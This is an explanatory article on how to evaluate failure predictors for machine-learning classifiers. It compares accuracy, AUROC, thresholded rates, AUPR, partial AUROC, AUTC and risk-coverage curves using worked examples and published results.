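# Metrics for judging failure predictors of machine-learning classifiers

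## Failure predictors and their usual scores, accuracy and AUROC

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a chest scan "tumour" or "no tumour", or match a camera image to one of forty road signs. Classifiers make mistakes, sometimes with high confidence. A failure predictor is a second function that runs alongside the classifier and gives each prediction a failure score. A higher score means the prediction is more likely to be wrong. A monitor is a failure predictor with a threshold and a rule for what happens when a score exceeds it. Failure prediction is also called misclassification detection, error detection or selective classification, and it originated in the "reject option" that Chow studied for pattern recognition long before deep learning.

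Researchers have proposed many failure scores, and which one looks best depends on the metric. The two usual metrics are accuracy and AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Accuracy is nearly useless for judging failure predictors. AUROC is a sound measure only of the order in which a failure predictor ranks predictions, but people routinely read it as a measure of several other things.

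A failure predictor is needed because nobody knows the right answer while the classifier is running. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 papers, notes that true labels are often unavailable after deployment, so engineers watch proxies such as drift, a change over time in the data a system receives. Drift monitoring concerns the health of a whole system, whereas a failure predictor works on one prediction at a time. An evaluator can grade a failure predictor only on data whose true labels are known.

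### The simplest failure score

Most neural classifiers end in a softmax, a function that turns the network's raw outputs z₁, …, z_K (one for each of K classes) into positive numbers that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The classifier predicts the class with the largest p_k. The simplest failure score reuses that same number:

s(x) = 1 − max_k p_k(x)

If a classifier gives three classes probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, the failure score is 0.10, which is one minus the top probability. If the probabilities are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the score is 0.60. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested this score on images, text and speech, and found that wrong predictions tend to have lower top probabilities than right ones. But the probabilities were far too high. On CIFAR-10, a standard set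 of small photographs in ten classes, their network got 4.96% of the test images wrong, and its average top probability on those images was still 80%. So a score can rank predictions well even when its value means little as a probability. Calibration concerns whether the value can also be used as a probability.

The softmax baseline is still hard to beat after ten years. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, found that many popular methods for fixing overconfidence, or for spotting inputs unlike the training data, made it harder to tell wrong predictions from right ones. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, scored each image by whether its prediction stayed the same under six mild changes, such as a slight rotation or some blur. On clean images, this score did worse on average than the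 softmax baseline in every model family they tested, and for one family it took 8 to 15 times the computation.

The baseline still has an obvious weakness. When the classifier makes an error with near-certainty, that error gets a failure score near zero, as do thousands of correct predictions. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, attribute this to reducing everything the network has computed to one number. In one of their image networks, the last internal layer has 768 dimensions, but for small changes around any given input, the top probability responds to only one direction in that layer. Their remedy adds a distance measured in the layer, and it helped most on an unusual kind of photograph, where the baseline was weak.

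### Rejecting, calling a human, stopping

A failure score has no effect unless something acts on it. The mildest action is to reject the prediction and let the rest of the system handle the input. Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025), in *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, give the example of a car that uses its GPS data when it cannot read a road sign with enough confidence. Their classifiers can decline to answer, and the aim is to replace wrong answers with refusals. They also note that a classifier that always declines makes no errors but is useless.

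A system can also use the score to decide when to call a human. A diagnosis network can pass a doubtful case to a doctor, as Zhu and colleagues suggest, and the car can ask its driver to take over. Alternatively, the monitor can stop the system by triggering emergency braking or handing control to a simpler, safer controller. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) points out that neither response is safe by default, since a driver may have no time to react and braking hard on a motorway creates its own danger.

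The same false alarm therefore triggers a database query in one system, takes a few minutes of a doctor's time in another and possibly causes a collision in a third. Neither accuracy nor AUROC can account for these differences.

### Alarms against failures

Suppose a classifier makes 10,000 predictions, of which 500 are wrong, so the failure prevalence is 5%. A monitor raises 1,000 alarms, 350 of them on wrong predictions. Each prediction then belongs in one of four cells, according to whether it is wrong and whether the monitor raised an alarm.

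| | Prediction wrong (failure) | Prediction correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 350 (true positives) | 650 (false positives) | 1,000 |
| No alarm | 150 (false negatives) | 8,850 (true negatives) | 9,000 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The rates follow from the cells:

- The detection rate is the share of failures that raise an alarm, 350 / 500 = 70%. Other names for it are true positive rate, recall and sensitivity.
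- The false-alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of correct predictions that raise an alarm, 650 / 9,500 = 6.8%.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are real failures, 350 / 1,000 = 35%.

The 150 wrong predictions that raise no alarm are silent failures, which the system accepts. Each threshold gives a detection rate and a false-alarm rate, which together are the monitor's operating point.

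"Positive" here means that the classifier's prediction is wrong. Ferreira and colleagues use the same convention, as does *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey that covers failure detection in robots. Other authors count correct predictions as positive, so their "true positive rate" is the share of correct predictions that the monitor accepts. Hendrycks and Gimpel report some of their results under both conventions.

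The monitor's accuracy is the share of all predictions for which it correctly raises an alarm or stays silent: (350 + 8,850) / 10,000 = 92%. A monitor that never raises an alarm is right about all 9,500 correct predictions and wrong about all 500 failures, so its accuracy is 95%. This is higher than the first monitor's accuracy, even though the first monitor detects 70% of the failures.

If a monitor is silenced, its true alarms become misses and its false alarms become correct silences, so its accuracy changes by the number of false alarms minus the number of true ones, divided by the number of predictions. A monitor that never raises an alarm is therefore more accurate than any monitor with precision below 50%. A radiologist might gladly check three scans to find one missed tumour, but a monitor with that precision would have lower accuracy than a silent one. The problem gets worse as the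 classifier improves. When 1% of the classifier's predictions are wrong, the silent monitor is 99% accurate. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel do not rely on accuracy, and Ferreira and colleagues give the same warning about it.

### AUROC as a curve and as a probability

AUROC avoids the problem by using every threshold instead of just one. When the threshold is above every score, nothing raises an alarm, so the detection rate and the false-alarm rate are both 0. As the threshold is lowered, more predictions raise alarms, until all of them do and both rates are 1. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate (vertical axis) against the false-alarm rate (horizontal axis) across these thresholds, and AUROC is the area under it. A perfect failure predictor reaches a detection rate of 1 before its first false alarm, so its AUROC is 1. Scores unrelated to correctness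 give, on average, a diagonal line and an AUROC of 0.5.

The same number has a second reading, usually the more helpful one. Pick a failure at random and a correct prediction at random. AUROC is the probability that the failure has the higher score, with a tie counting as half. For m failures and n correct predictions,

AUROC = (1 / mn) × Σ over all pairs of [1 if s(failure) > s(correct), ½ if they are equal, 0 otherwise]

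An example with five predictions shows why AUROC is both the share of pairs ranked correctly and the area under the curve. Suppose two failures have scores 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct predictions have scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. There are six pairs of a failure and a correct prediction. The failure at 0.9 scores higher than all three correct predictions, and the failure at 0.4 scores higher than two, so the AUROC is 5/6. On the graph, each correct prediction that the falling threshold passes moves the curve right by 1/3, at a height equal to the share of failures already above the threshold. That height is 1/2 for the prediction at 0.6 and 1 for the other two, so the area is (1/2 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 5/6. The area is the average, over the correct predictions, of the share of failures that score higher, so it counts the same pairs, grouped by correct prediction. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating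 Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) has the proof for continuous scores, and *Resolving power* (2023) credits the ranking interpretation to Green and Swets (1966) and Hanley and McNeil (1982).

In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier that got 708 of 10,000 test images wrong. The softmax baseline reached an AUROC of 0.923, meaning that a random error received a higher failure score than a random correct prediction about 92% of the time. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported AUROCs of 0.93 on CIFAR-10, 0.87 on the harder, hundred-class CIFAR-100 and 0.82 on film-review sentiment.

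### Two monitors that both score 0.80

Return to the 10,000 predictions with 500 failures, which make 500 × 9,500 = 4,750,000 pairs, and take two invented monitors.

Monitor A gives 300 of the 500 failures the highest scores and mixes the other 200 at random with the 9,500 correct predictions. The top 300 failures score higher than the correct prediction in all 300 × 9,500 = 2,850,000 of their pairs. The other 200 score higher in half of their 1,900,000 pairs on average, which adds 950,000. The AUROC is 3,800,000 / 4,750,000 = 0.80.

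Monitor B scatters all 500 failures randomly among its 4,300 highest scores. The other 3,800 scores in that group belong to correct predictions, and the remaining 5,700 correct predictions score lower than any failure. The failures therefore score higher in all 500 × 5,700 = 2,850,000 pairs with those 5,700 predictions, and in half of the 500 × 3,800 = 1,900,000 pairs within the top group, or 950,000. These are the same two counts as before, so the AUROC is again 0.80.

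The curves have very different shapes. Monitor A's rises vertically to a detection rate of 0.6 with no false alarms, then runs in a straight line to the top right corner. Monitor B's slopes up from the origin to a detection rate of 1 at a false-alarm rate of 0.4, then stays flat. Monitor A can find 300 failures without a false alarm, but it ranks the other 200 no better than chance. Monitor B can find all 500, but only with 3,800 false alarms, and no stretch of its ranking contains only failures. Someone who must choose between them will probably have a strong preference, even though their AUROCs are equal.

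### Why AUROC became the standard, and what it leaves out

One good reason for AUROC's popularity is that it does not require a threshold. Someone comparing failure scores in a benchmark does not know how harmful a false alarm will be to a future user, and so cannot sensibly choose a threshold for that user.

AUROC also uses only the order of the scores, so it can be used to compare predictors whose scores have different ranges. With ten classes, the softmax baseline runs from 0 to 0.9, the entropy of the class probabilities (a measure of how evenly they are spread) runs from 0 to about 2.3, and a distance inside the network has no upper limit. Gogulapati reports AUROCs of 0.9230 for the baseline, 0.9233 for entropy and 0.8224 for distance. The experiment used one dataset and one trained network, so entropy and the baseline are effectively tied, but distance did clearly worse.

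The detection rate is calculated from the failures alone and the false-alarm rate from the correct predictions alone, so changing the prevalence of failures does not change the ROC curve, provided that the scores within each group stay the same. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 whether failures are common or rare. *Routine laboratory trajectories encode the onset of organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) treats this as a strength, because it allows comparison across diagnoses of different frequency, and as a limitation, because AUROC does not show what precision is achievable at a given frequency.

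Researchers disagree about whether AUROC is a good measure when failures are rare. Hendrycks and Gimpel considered it less than ideal when one class is far rarer than the other, so they also reported AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against detection rate. On CIFAR-10, the scores with an AUROC of 93% had an AUPR of 43%, while random scores would have an AUPR of 5%. Many people concluded that AUPR is the better measure for rare failures. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues reject that as a general rule in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024), and *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) attributes AUPR's lower values to the two areas measuring different things. That seems right. AUROC does not exaggerate how well a score ranks, but it doesn't measure precision, which has to be reported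 separately.

AUROC also doesn't show how a monitor performs at the single threshold it uses in service, because it covers every threshold. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026), an audit of surveillance-video detectors, found a median of 26,406 false alarms per hour at the threshold that catches 90% of anomalous frames, even on the detectors' home datasets. AUROC doesn't reflect how common failures are either. At the detection and false-alarm rates in the table above, reducing the failures from 500 to 50 lowers precision from 35% to about 5%. AUROC also omits the classifier's accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 results of Zhu and colleagues, the softmax baseline has an AUROC of 93.14% on two different networks, one of which makes about 409 errors per 10,000 images and the other about 522. AUROC doesn't measure how quickly a detector responds. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting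 abnormal conditions in systems that learn by trial and error, describes detectors that separate normal from abnormal scores well but are slow to cross their alarm threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale, which they called debatable, on which an AUROC of 80% to 90% counts as "good". *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* holds that no AUROC value is high enough to label a model useful, because AUROC ignores the consequences of each kind of mistake.

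## Detection and false-alarm rates at a chosen threshold

To judge a monitor at a single operating point, evaluators usually fix either the false-alarm rate, say at 1%, or the detection rate, usually at 95%, and report the other. Many papers call the false-alarm rate at 95% detection FPR95 or FPR@95. Fixing the false-alarm rate suits systems where interruptions must be rare, while fixing the detection rate suits those where misses must be rare.

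The calculation is the same in both cases. The evaluator sorts the predictions by failure score, lowers the threshold from the highest score until the fixed rate reaches its target, and reports the other rate at that threshold.

### Monitors A and B at two thresholds

There are 9,500 correct predictions, so a 1% false-alarm rate allows 95 false alarms. Monitor A catches 300 failures before its first false alarm. It ranks the other 200 at random, so a threshold that flags 1% of the correct predictions also flags about 1% of those 200, or about two more failures. Its detection rate is therefore 302 of 500, or 60.4%. Monitor B's 95 false alarms are 2.5% of the 3,800 correct predictions in its top group, so it catches about 2.5% of the failures, which is 12 or 13.

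To detect 95% of the 500 failures, each monitor must flag 475. Monitor A already flags 300, so it needs another 175 of the 200 failures it cannot distinguish from correct predictions. Flagging 87.5% of those failures means also flagging 87.5% of the correct predictions. Monitor B must flag 95% of its top group, which includes 3,610 of the 3,800 correct predictions there, or 38% of all correct predictions.

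| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Detection rate at a 1% false-alarm rate | 60.4% | 2.5% |
| False-alarm rate at 95% detection | 87.5% | 38% |

The two ROC curves cross at a false-alarm rate of about 29% and a detection rate of about 71%. Monitor A detects more failures at lower false-alarm rates, and Monitor B detects more at higher ones. AUROC combines both ranges, so these advantages cancel out. AUROC also does not show that even Monitor B would flag 4,085 of the 10,000 predictions at 95% detection. A user who needs that detection rate might reasonably choose neither monitor.

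### The same label for different quantities

The meaning of FPR95 depends on which class is treated as positive, and authors differ on this. Zhu and colleagues treat correct predictions as positive, so a 95% true positive rate means that 5% of correct predictions are falsely flagged as failures. Their false positives are missed failures, so their FPR95 is the share of failures missed at a 5% false-alarm rate. If failures are the positive class, FPR95 is instead the share of correct predictions flagged when 95% of failures are detected.

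The choice of which class counts as positive can reverse the ranking of two monitors. With failures as positives, FPR95 is 87.5% for Monitor A and 38% for Monitor B. With correct predictions as positives, FPR95 is the share of failures missed at a 5% false-alarm rate, which is 38% for Monitor A and 87.5% for Monitor B. The values swap exactly because the two monitors' curves happen to be mirror images. A reader who assumes the wrong convention will pick the wrong monitor.

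Confusion over which class counts as positive is well known in out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, the neighbouring task of spotting inputs unlike the training data. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, found that some papers treat familiar inputs as positive, others treat unfamiliar inputs as positive, and some never specify. Later papers still differ in how they define FPR95. *Disentangled Graph Prompting for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2026) defines it as the rate at which a detector flags familiar inputs. *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a study of arc welding, defines it as the rate at which a detector lets unfamiliar inputs through. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* (2024), which proposes a training method for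 failure prediction, spells out the abbreviation but doesn't say which class is positive.

A rate at a threshold depends on which class counts as positive, so it needs a full description, such as "share of failures missed when 5% of correct predictions raise an alarm". AUROC stays the same if an evaluator swaps the classes and reverses the scores, because every correctly ranked pair is still correctly ranked.

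Zhu and colleagues report a case in which two methods had nearly equal AUROCs but missed different shares of failures at the same false-alarm rate. On CIFAR-10, with one type of network, they compared the softmax baseline with outlier exposure, which trains the network to be unconfident on unrelated images. The AUROCs were 93.14% for the baseline and 93.09% for outlier exposure, a gap that would normally count as a tie. At a 5% false-alarm rate, however, the baseline missed 30.15% of failures and outlier exposure missed 38.78%. The network trained with outlier exposure also made slightly more errors, so it had about 173 undetected failures per 10,000 images, compared with about 123 for the baseline.

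### Precision and the number of alarms in a day

For a reviewer who has to check the alarms, the number that matters is precision, which depends on failure prevalence as well as on the two rates. Write π for the prevalence, d for the detection rate and f for the false-alarm rate. Among all predictions, a share πd are failures that raise an alarm, and a share (1 − π)f are correct predictions that raise one. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two, which is Bayes' rule:

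precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

The same rule is easier to calculate mentally using odds. The odds that an alarm is real equal the odds of failure before the alarm, π / (1 − π), multiplied by the ratio of the detection rate to the false-alarm rate, d / f. A monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate multiplies the odds by 18. If 5% of predictions fail, the odds go from 1:19 to 18:19, and precision is about 49%. If 0.1% fail, they go from 1:999 to 18:999, and precision is under 2%.

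Suppose the classifier makes 10,000 predictions a day and a person spends two minutes on each alarm.

| Failure prevalence | Failures per day | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 450 | 475 | 49% | 31 hours |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% | 20 hours |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% | 17 hours |

Failures fall by 98% from the first row to the last, but review time falls by only 45%, because almost all the remaining work is false alarms. In the last row, the reviewer opens about 56 alarms for each real failure. The reviewer will probably start dismissing alarms without checking them, and will then miss some of the 90% of failures that the predictor flags.

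By the same formula, for half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate f must equal dπ / (1 − π). At a detection rate d of 90% and a prevalence π of 0.1%, f is 0.09%, more than fifty times lower than the 5% at which papers often report their results. A benchmark result at 5% is weak evidence of whether a monitor can reach 0.09%, because that depends on the few correct predictions with the highest scores.

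The threshold often depends on how many alarms reviewers have time to check. If one person can check 100 alarms a day, the threshold is set to produce 100. With 500 failures among the 10,000 predictions, Monitor A's top 100 are all failures, whereas Monitor B's top 100 contain about 12. If a large team could check 4,300 alarms, Monitor B would catch all 500 failures and Monitor A about 382. The choice between the monitors therefore depends on how many alarms the team can check and on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm.

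### The area under the precision-recall curve

Like AUROC, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR) has a second interpretation. It is the average precision obtained by setting the threshold at each failure's score in turn.

Monitor A's precision is 100% until the detection rate reaches 60%, then falls steeply, and the area under its precision-recall curve is about 0.65. For Monitor B, every threshold within the top group gives the same ratio of 500 failures to 3,800 correct predictions, so precision is constant at 11.6% and the area is 0.12. Random scores would give an area of 0.05, which is the prevalence of failures.

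Those figures use failures as the positive class, which Zhu and colleagues call AUPR-Error. AUPR-Success instead uses correct predictions as the positive class and ranks predictions from the most confident down. On this metric, Monitor A gets 0.979 and Monitor B gets 0.988, reversing their order. Monitor B does better because its 5,700 most trusted predictions contain no failures, while Monitor A's errors are spread all the way down to its lowest scores. The gap looks negligible only because random scores would already get 0.95.

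That compression makes AUPR-Success hard to use with an accurate classifier. On the same network as before, Zhu and colleagues tested ODIN, a score from OOD detection that slightly alters each input and softens the softmax. ODIN was much worse than the baseline at finding errors, with an AUROC of 74.70% against 93.14%, but its AUPR-Success was only slightly lower, at 97.99% against 99.59%. The difference was clear in AUPR-Error, at 22.11% against 42.03%.

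The table of alarms above illustrates the case for AUPR when failures are rare. A false-alarm rate of 5% looks small on a ROC curve, but at 0.1% prevalence it produces 500 false alarms alongside nine true ones. The precision-recall curve shows this because precision compares false alarms with true alarms rather than with the much larger number of correct predictions. *Bounded AUKS* (Zhang and Du, 2026) cites some support from industrial inspection, where Rafiei and colleagues found that precision-recall measures better reflected how well models located defects when defective pixels were very rare.

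McDermott and colleagues accept that precision matters but deny that rarity is a reason to compare models by AUPR. Their argument rests on a pair of formulas. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen failure, f(t) the false-alarm rate with the threshold at t, and a(t) the share of all predictions that raise an alarm there. Then

AUROC = 1 − E[f(t)]

AUPR = 1 − (1 − π) E[f(t) / a(t)]

where E is the average over failures. The second formula follows from the definition of precision, since (1 − π)f is the share of all predictions that are false alarms, and dividing by a gives the share of alarms that are false. Apart from the constant (1 − π), the only difference is the division by a(t). Near the top of the ranking few predictions raise an alarm, a(t) is small, and each false alarm weighs heavily. Further down it weighs little. AUROC gives all of them the same weight.

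Suppose a list of ten predictions contains two failures, at ranks 2 and 9, where rank 1 has the highest failure score. The precision at those ranks is 1/2 and 2/9, so AUPR, computed as the average of the two, is 0.36. Moving the upper failure from rank 2 to rank 1 raises AUPR by 0.25, while moving the lower one from rank 9 to rank 8 raises it by only 0.014. Each move corrects one of the 16 pairs of a failure and a correct prediction, so each raises AUROC by 1/16. McDermott and colleagues prove that correcting one neighbouring pair always improves AUROC by the same amount, but improves AUPR more the higher the pair is ranked.

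McDermott and colleagues argue that the choice between AUROC and AUPR should depend on where in the ranking mistakes matter, not on how rare failures are. They recommend AUROC when the consequences of mistakes aren't yet known, and also when misses have serious consequences, as in cancer screening, because the important mistakes then lie at low scores. They recommend AUPR when false alarms have serious consequences and only the top of the list will receive attention, as when a laboratory picks a few molecules for expensive tests. In response to the complaint that AUROC looks misleadingly high when failures are rare, they argue that a measure used for comparison needs to improve when the model does, and that how high its values run doesn't matter.

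They also object that tuning by AUPR can be unfair. If failures become very rare in one group of inputs, and the scores for that group are accurate probabilities, the single correction that most improves AUPR is almost certainly in the other group. For a failure predictor that covers scans from two hospitals, tuning by AUPR could concentrate improvement at the hospital where the classifier fails more often. In simulations with prevalences of 5% and 1%, tuning by AUPR favoured the group with the higher prevalence, and in one version AUROC for the other group fell. The results on four real datasets were weaker. They were mixed where the groups had similar prevalences, but the effect grew as the difference in prevalence increased.

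McDermott and colleagues also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that claim AUPR is better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. These citation habits explain how the belief spread, but the formulas show that it is false as a general rule.

AUPR is useful in failure prediction when, for example, a reviewer has time for only 100 alarms. The reviewer sees only the top of the ranking, where Monitor A is the better choice, and Monitor A has the higher AUPR-Error. The advice to use AUROC when misses are serious is less convincing. The two monitors have equal AUROC, but Monitor B is much better at 95% detection. If misses are serious enough to require 95% detection, it is better to compare false-alarm rates at that detection rate.

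AUPR has another weakness when the classifiers differ, because unlike AUROC it depends on prevalence. In the comparison above, outlier exposure has a higher AUPR-Error than the baseline (44.10% against 42.03%), although it misses more failures at a 5% false-alarm rate. Part of its advantage may come from making more errors, since higher prevalence alone raises precision. *Typicalness-Aware Learning for Failure Detection* reports a larger difference for one training method on CIFAR-100. AUPR-Error rose from 68.70% when the failures were ordinary misclassifications to 92.86% when the test added an equal number of images from outside the known classes, all of which count as failures. AUROC rose only from 85.58% to 88.92%. The added failures were of another kind and somewhat easier to detect, but prevalence also rose from about 28% to about 64%, which raised the AUPR of random scores as well.

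Benchmarks can set the prevalence by design. *OOD-RL-Bench* pairs each score from an abnormal run with one from a clean run at the same moment, so half of the scores are positive. It uses AUPR only as a secondary diagnostic. An AUPR from such a test does not directly measure precision in a system that fails once in a thousand predictions.

### Partial AUROC

Partial AUROC is the area under only part of the ROC curve, typically from a false-alarm rate of zero up to some limit. Dividing it by the width of that range gives the average detection rate within the range. With a limit of 5%, this average is 0.61 for Monitor A, 0.06 for Monitor B and 0.025 for random scores. It depends less on the exact threshold than a single detection rate does, and it excludes thresholds that produce too many false alarms to be usable.

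The evaluator has to choose the range, and this choice can determine which monitor scores better. If the range of false-alarm rates starts at zero, Monitor A scores better for every upper limit below 100%, because its early lead disappears only when the whole curve is included. Monitor B scores better if the range instead covers detection rates between 95% and 100%, where Monitor A flags 94% of correct predictions on average and Monitor B flags 39%.

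Zhang and Du review related measures from inspection research. One of these, AUPRO, averages how much of each defective region a detector finds, often over false-alarm rates up to 5%. They object that this range includes thresholds so high that the detector finds very little. AUPIMO, a measure by Bertoldo and colleagues that they also discuss, excludes such thresholds by setting a lower limit on the false-alarm rate. The review also describes a simpler approach by Baitieva and colleagues, who report the detection rate at 2% false alarms and the share of normal items passed when the detector misses 2% of defects. For Monitors A and B, these two numbers would be more informative than any single area under a curve.

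### The Area Under the Threshold Curve

Every measure so far depends only on the order of the scores. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that how far apart the scores are also matters. Suppose one detector scores all familiar images near 0 and all unfamiliar ones near 1, while another scores them 0.49 and 0.51. Both have an AUROC of 1. Almost any threshold works for the first detector, but for the second, a threshold of 0.48 flags every image and a threshold of 0.52 flags none.

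Their measure, the Area Under the Threshold Curve (AUTC), plots two error rates against the threshold as it moves from 0 to 1. One is the false-alarm rate. The other is the miss rate, one minus the detection rate. AUTC is the average of the two areas, and lower is better:

AUTC = (area under the false-alarm rate + area under the miss rate) / 2

For scores between 0 and 1, the area under the false-alarm rate is just the average score of the negative class, and the area under the miss rate is one minus the average score of the positive class. So AUTC reduces to

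AUTC = (1 − (average score of positives − average score of negatives)) / 2

AUTC is 0 when all positives score 1 and all negatives score 0, and 0.5 when the two classes have equal average scores. The detector with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 has an AUTC of 0.49, almost as bad as chance, although it can separate the classes perfectly. AUTC therefore penalises a small gap between the average scores even when the ranking contains no mistakes. It cannot be calculated for monitors A and B until the items in their rankings are assigned scores.

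Humblot-Renaux and colleagues illustrate AUTC with nine imaginary detectors in three rows, with equal AUROC within each row. In the top row all three have a perfect AUROC, but one has a wide gap between the scores of the two classes and another has hardly any. One detector in the middle row has an AUROC above 95% but the worst AUTC of all nine, because its scores for the two classes are so close together. Another in that row, whose classes also overlap, has one of the two best AUTC values, better than that of a top-row detector that makes no ranking mistakes. Whether this ordering improves on AUROC's depends on how hard it is to place the threshold.

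They also tried two real detectors, ODIN and SNGP, on networks trained on CIFAR-10. SNGP is a network designed so that its scores reflect distance from the training data. The unfamiliar images came from three other collections. Each cell in the table gives the percentage for ODIN first, then SNGP.

| Unfamiliar images | AUROC | AUTC (lower is better) | Missed at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
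| Tiny ImageNet (objects) | 99.11 / 97.38 | 33.57 / 26.42 | 4.30 / 14.11 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 97.89 / 99.09 | 35.21 / 16.13 | 11.40 / 5.02 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.90 / 99.06 | 40.41 / 18.32 | 50.92 / 4.95 |

SNGP has the better AUTC in all three rows. On Tiny ImageNet, however, it is the wrong choice at 5% false alarms, because it misses more than three times as many unfamiliar images as ODIN. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues point out that each detector's miss rate changed most between two plausible thresholds on the collection where its AUTC was highest. That supports using AUTC to compare collections for one detector. It fails as a comparison between detectors on Tiny ImageNet, where ODIN has the worse AUTC but its miss rate changed by about 4 points, compared with 11 for SNGP. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues leave open whether a wider separation makes detection more robust in practice.

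More fundamentally, rescaling the scores can change AUTC without changing any decisions. Suppose a failure predictor gives every correct prediction 0.01 and every failure 0.25. Its AUTC is (0.01 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.38. Taking the square root of every score changes the values to 0.1 and 0.5, and AUTC improves to (0.1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.30. The ranking is the same, and a threshold of 0.09 on the old scale raises the same alarms as 0.3 on the new one. Scores without an upper limit, such as distances inside a network, need rescaling before AUTC applies, and the choice of formula influences the result.

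Humblot-Renaux and colleagues list this sensitivity among the limits of AUTC. They also note that AUTC weighs misses and false alarms equally, and they advise reporting it with both error rates at a fixed threshold that the evaluator has not tuned on the test data. Zhang and Du's Bounded AUKS averages the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate over a limited range of thresholds, which they derive from the scores of normal items. Multiplying all scores by a constant scales that range too, so the result stays the same, but taking the square root of the scores can still change it.

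## Error rates among the predictions a system keeps

A monitor that rejects doubtful predictions passes only the others to the rest of the system. Coverage is the share of all predictions that the monitor accepts. Selective risk is the error rate among the accepted ones.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write the monitor's decision as a function g(x), which is 1 if the monitor accepts the prediction for input x and 0 if it rejects it. Let ℓᵢ be 1 if prediction i is wrong and 0 if it is correct. Then, for m test inputs,

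coverage = (1 / m) × Σ g(xᵢ)

selective risk = (1 / m) × Σ ℓᵢ g(xᵢ) / coverage

The monitor with 1,000 alarms in 10,000 predictions accepts the other 9,000, so its coverage is 90%. Of those 9,000 predictions, 150 are wrong, which gives a selective risk of 1.7%. Without the monitor, the error rate would be 5%.

Selective risk depends on both the classifier and the monitor, so it doesn't show by itself how good the monitor is. A classifier with 5% errors, paired with a monitor that rejects a random tenth of its predictions, has a selective risk of 5%. A classifier with 10% errors has the same selective risk at the same coverage if its monitor catches 55% of the errors, even though that monitor is much better.

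### A curve from ten predictions

Each threshold gives one pair of coverage and selective risk. Moving the threshold through all the scores gives the risk-coverage curve, with coverage on the horizontal axis. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (Luo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple calculation for when no two scores are tied. If the predictions are sorted from most to least trusted, the selective risk for the first i predictions is the share of them that are wrong.

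In this example, ten predictions are ranked from most to least trusted, and those at positions 4, 8 and 10 are wrong. The last column shows the same predictions in a perfect order, with all three failures at the end.

| Coverage | Prediction added | Failures accepted | Selective risk | Selective risk, perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | correct | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | correct | 0 | 0% | 0% |
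| 30% | correct | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 40% | wrong | 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 50% | correct | 1 | 20% | 0% |
| 60% | correct | 1 | 17% | 0% |
| 70% | correct | 1 | 14% | 0% |
| 80% | wrong | 2 | 25% | 13% |
| 90% | correct | 2 | 22% | 22% |
| 100% | wrong | 3 | 30% | 30% |

As coverage increases, the curve rises with each failure and falls with each correct prediction, so rejecting more predictions does not always lower the selective risk. Here the risk is 14% at 70% coverage but 25% at 40%.

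Every curve ends at the classifier's overall error rate, because at 100% coverage the monitor rejects nothing. A random order gives, on average, a flat line at that rate, which is 30% in this example. With a perfect order, the risk is zero until coverage equals the classifier's accuracy. Beyond that point every added prediction is a failure, so the risk at coverage c is 1 − (1 − π) / c, where π is the failure prevalence.

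Real classifiers fall well short of the perfect curve. Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Empirical Optimal Risk to Quantify Model Trustworthiness for Failure Detection*, examined a network that correctly classifies about 84% of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes. A perfect ranking would leave no errors among the most trusted 84% of predictions. Ranking by the network's own confidence left an error rate of about 8% in that group by their reading of the curve, or 9.9% by their table of results. At this coverage, the monitor rejects as many predictions as there are failures, so its precision and detection rate are equal, at roughly one half.

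### Fixing the coverage or fixing the risk

The curve can be read in two ways, which *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) states as separate problems. One is to find the lowest selective risk at a required coverage, which suits a hospital whose doctors can review only a tenth of the scans. The other is to find the highest coverage at a permitted selective risk, which suits a system that must not exceed a certain error rate, however many predictions it rejects.

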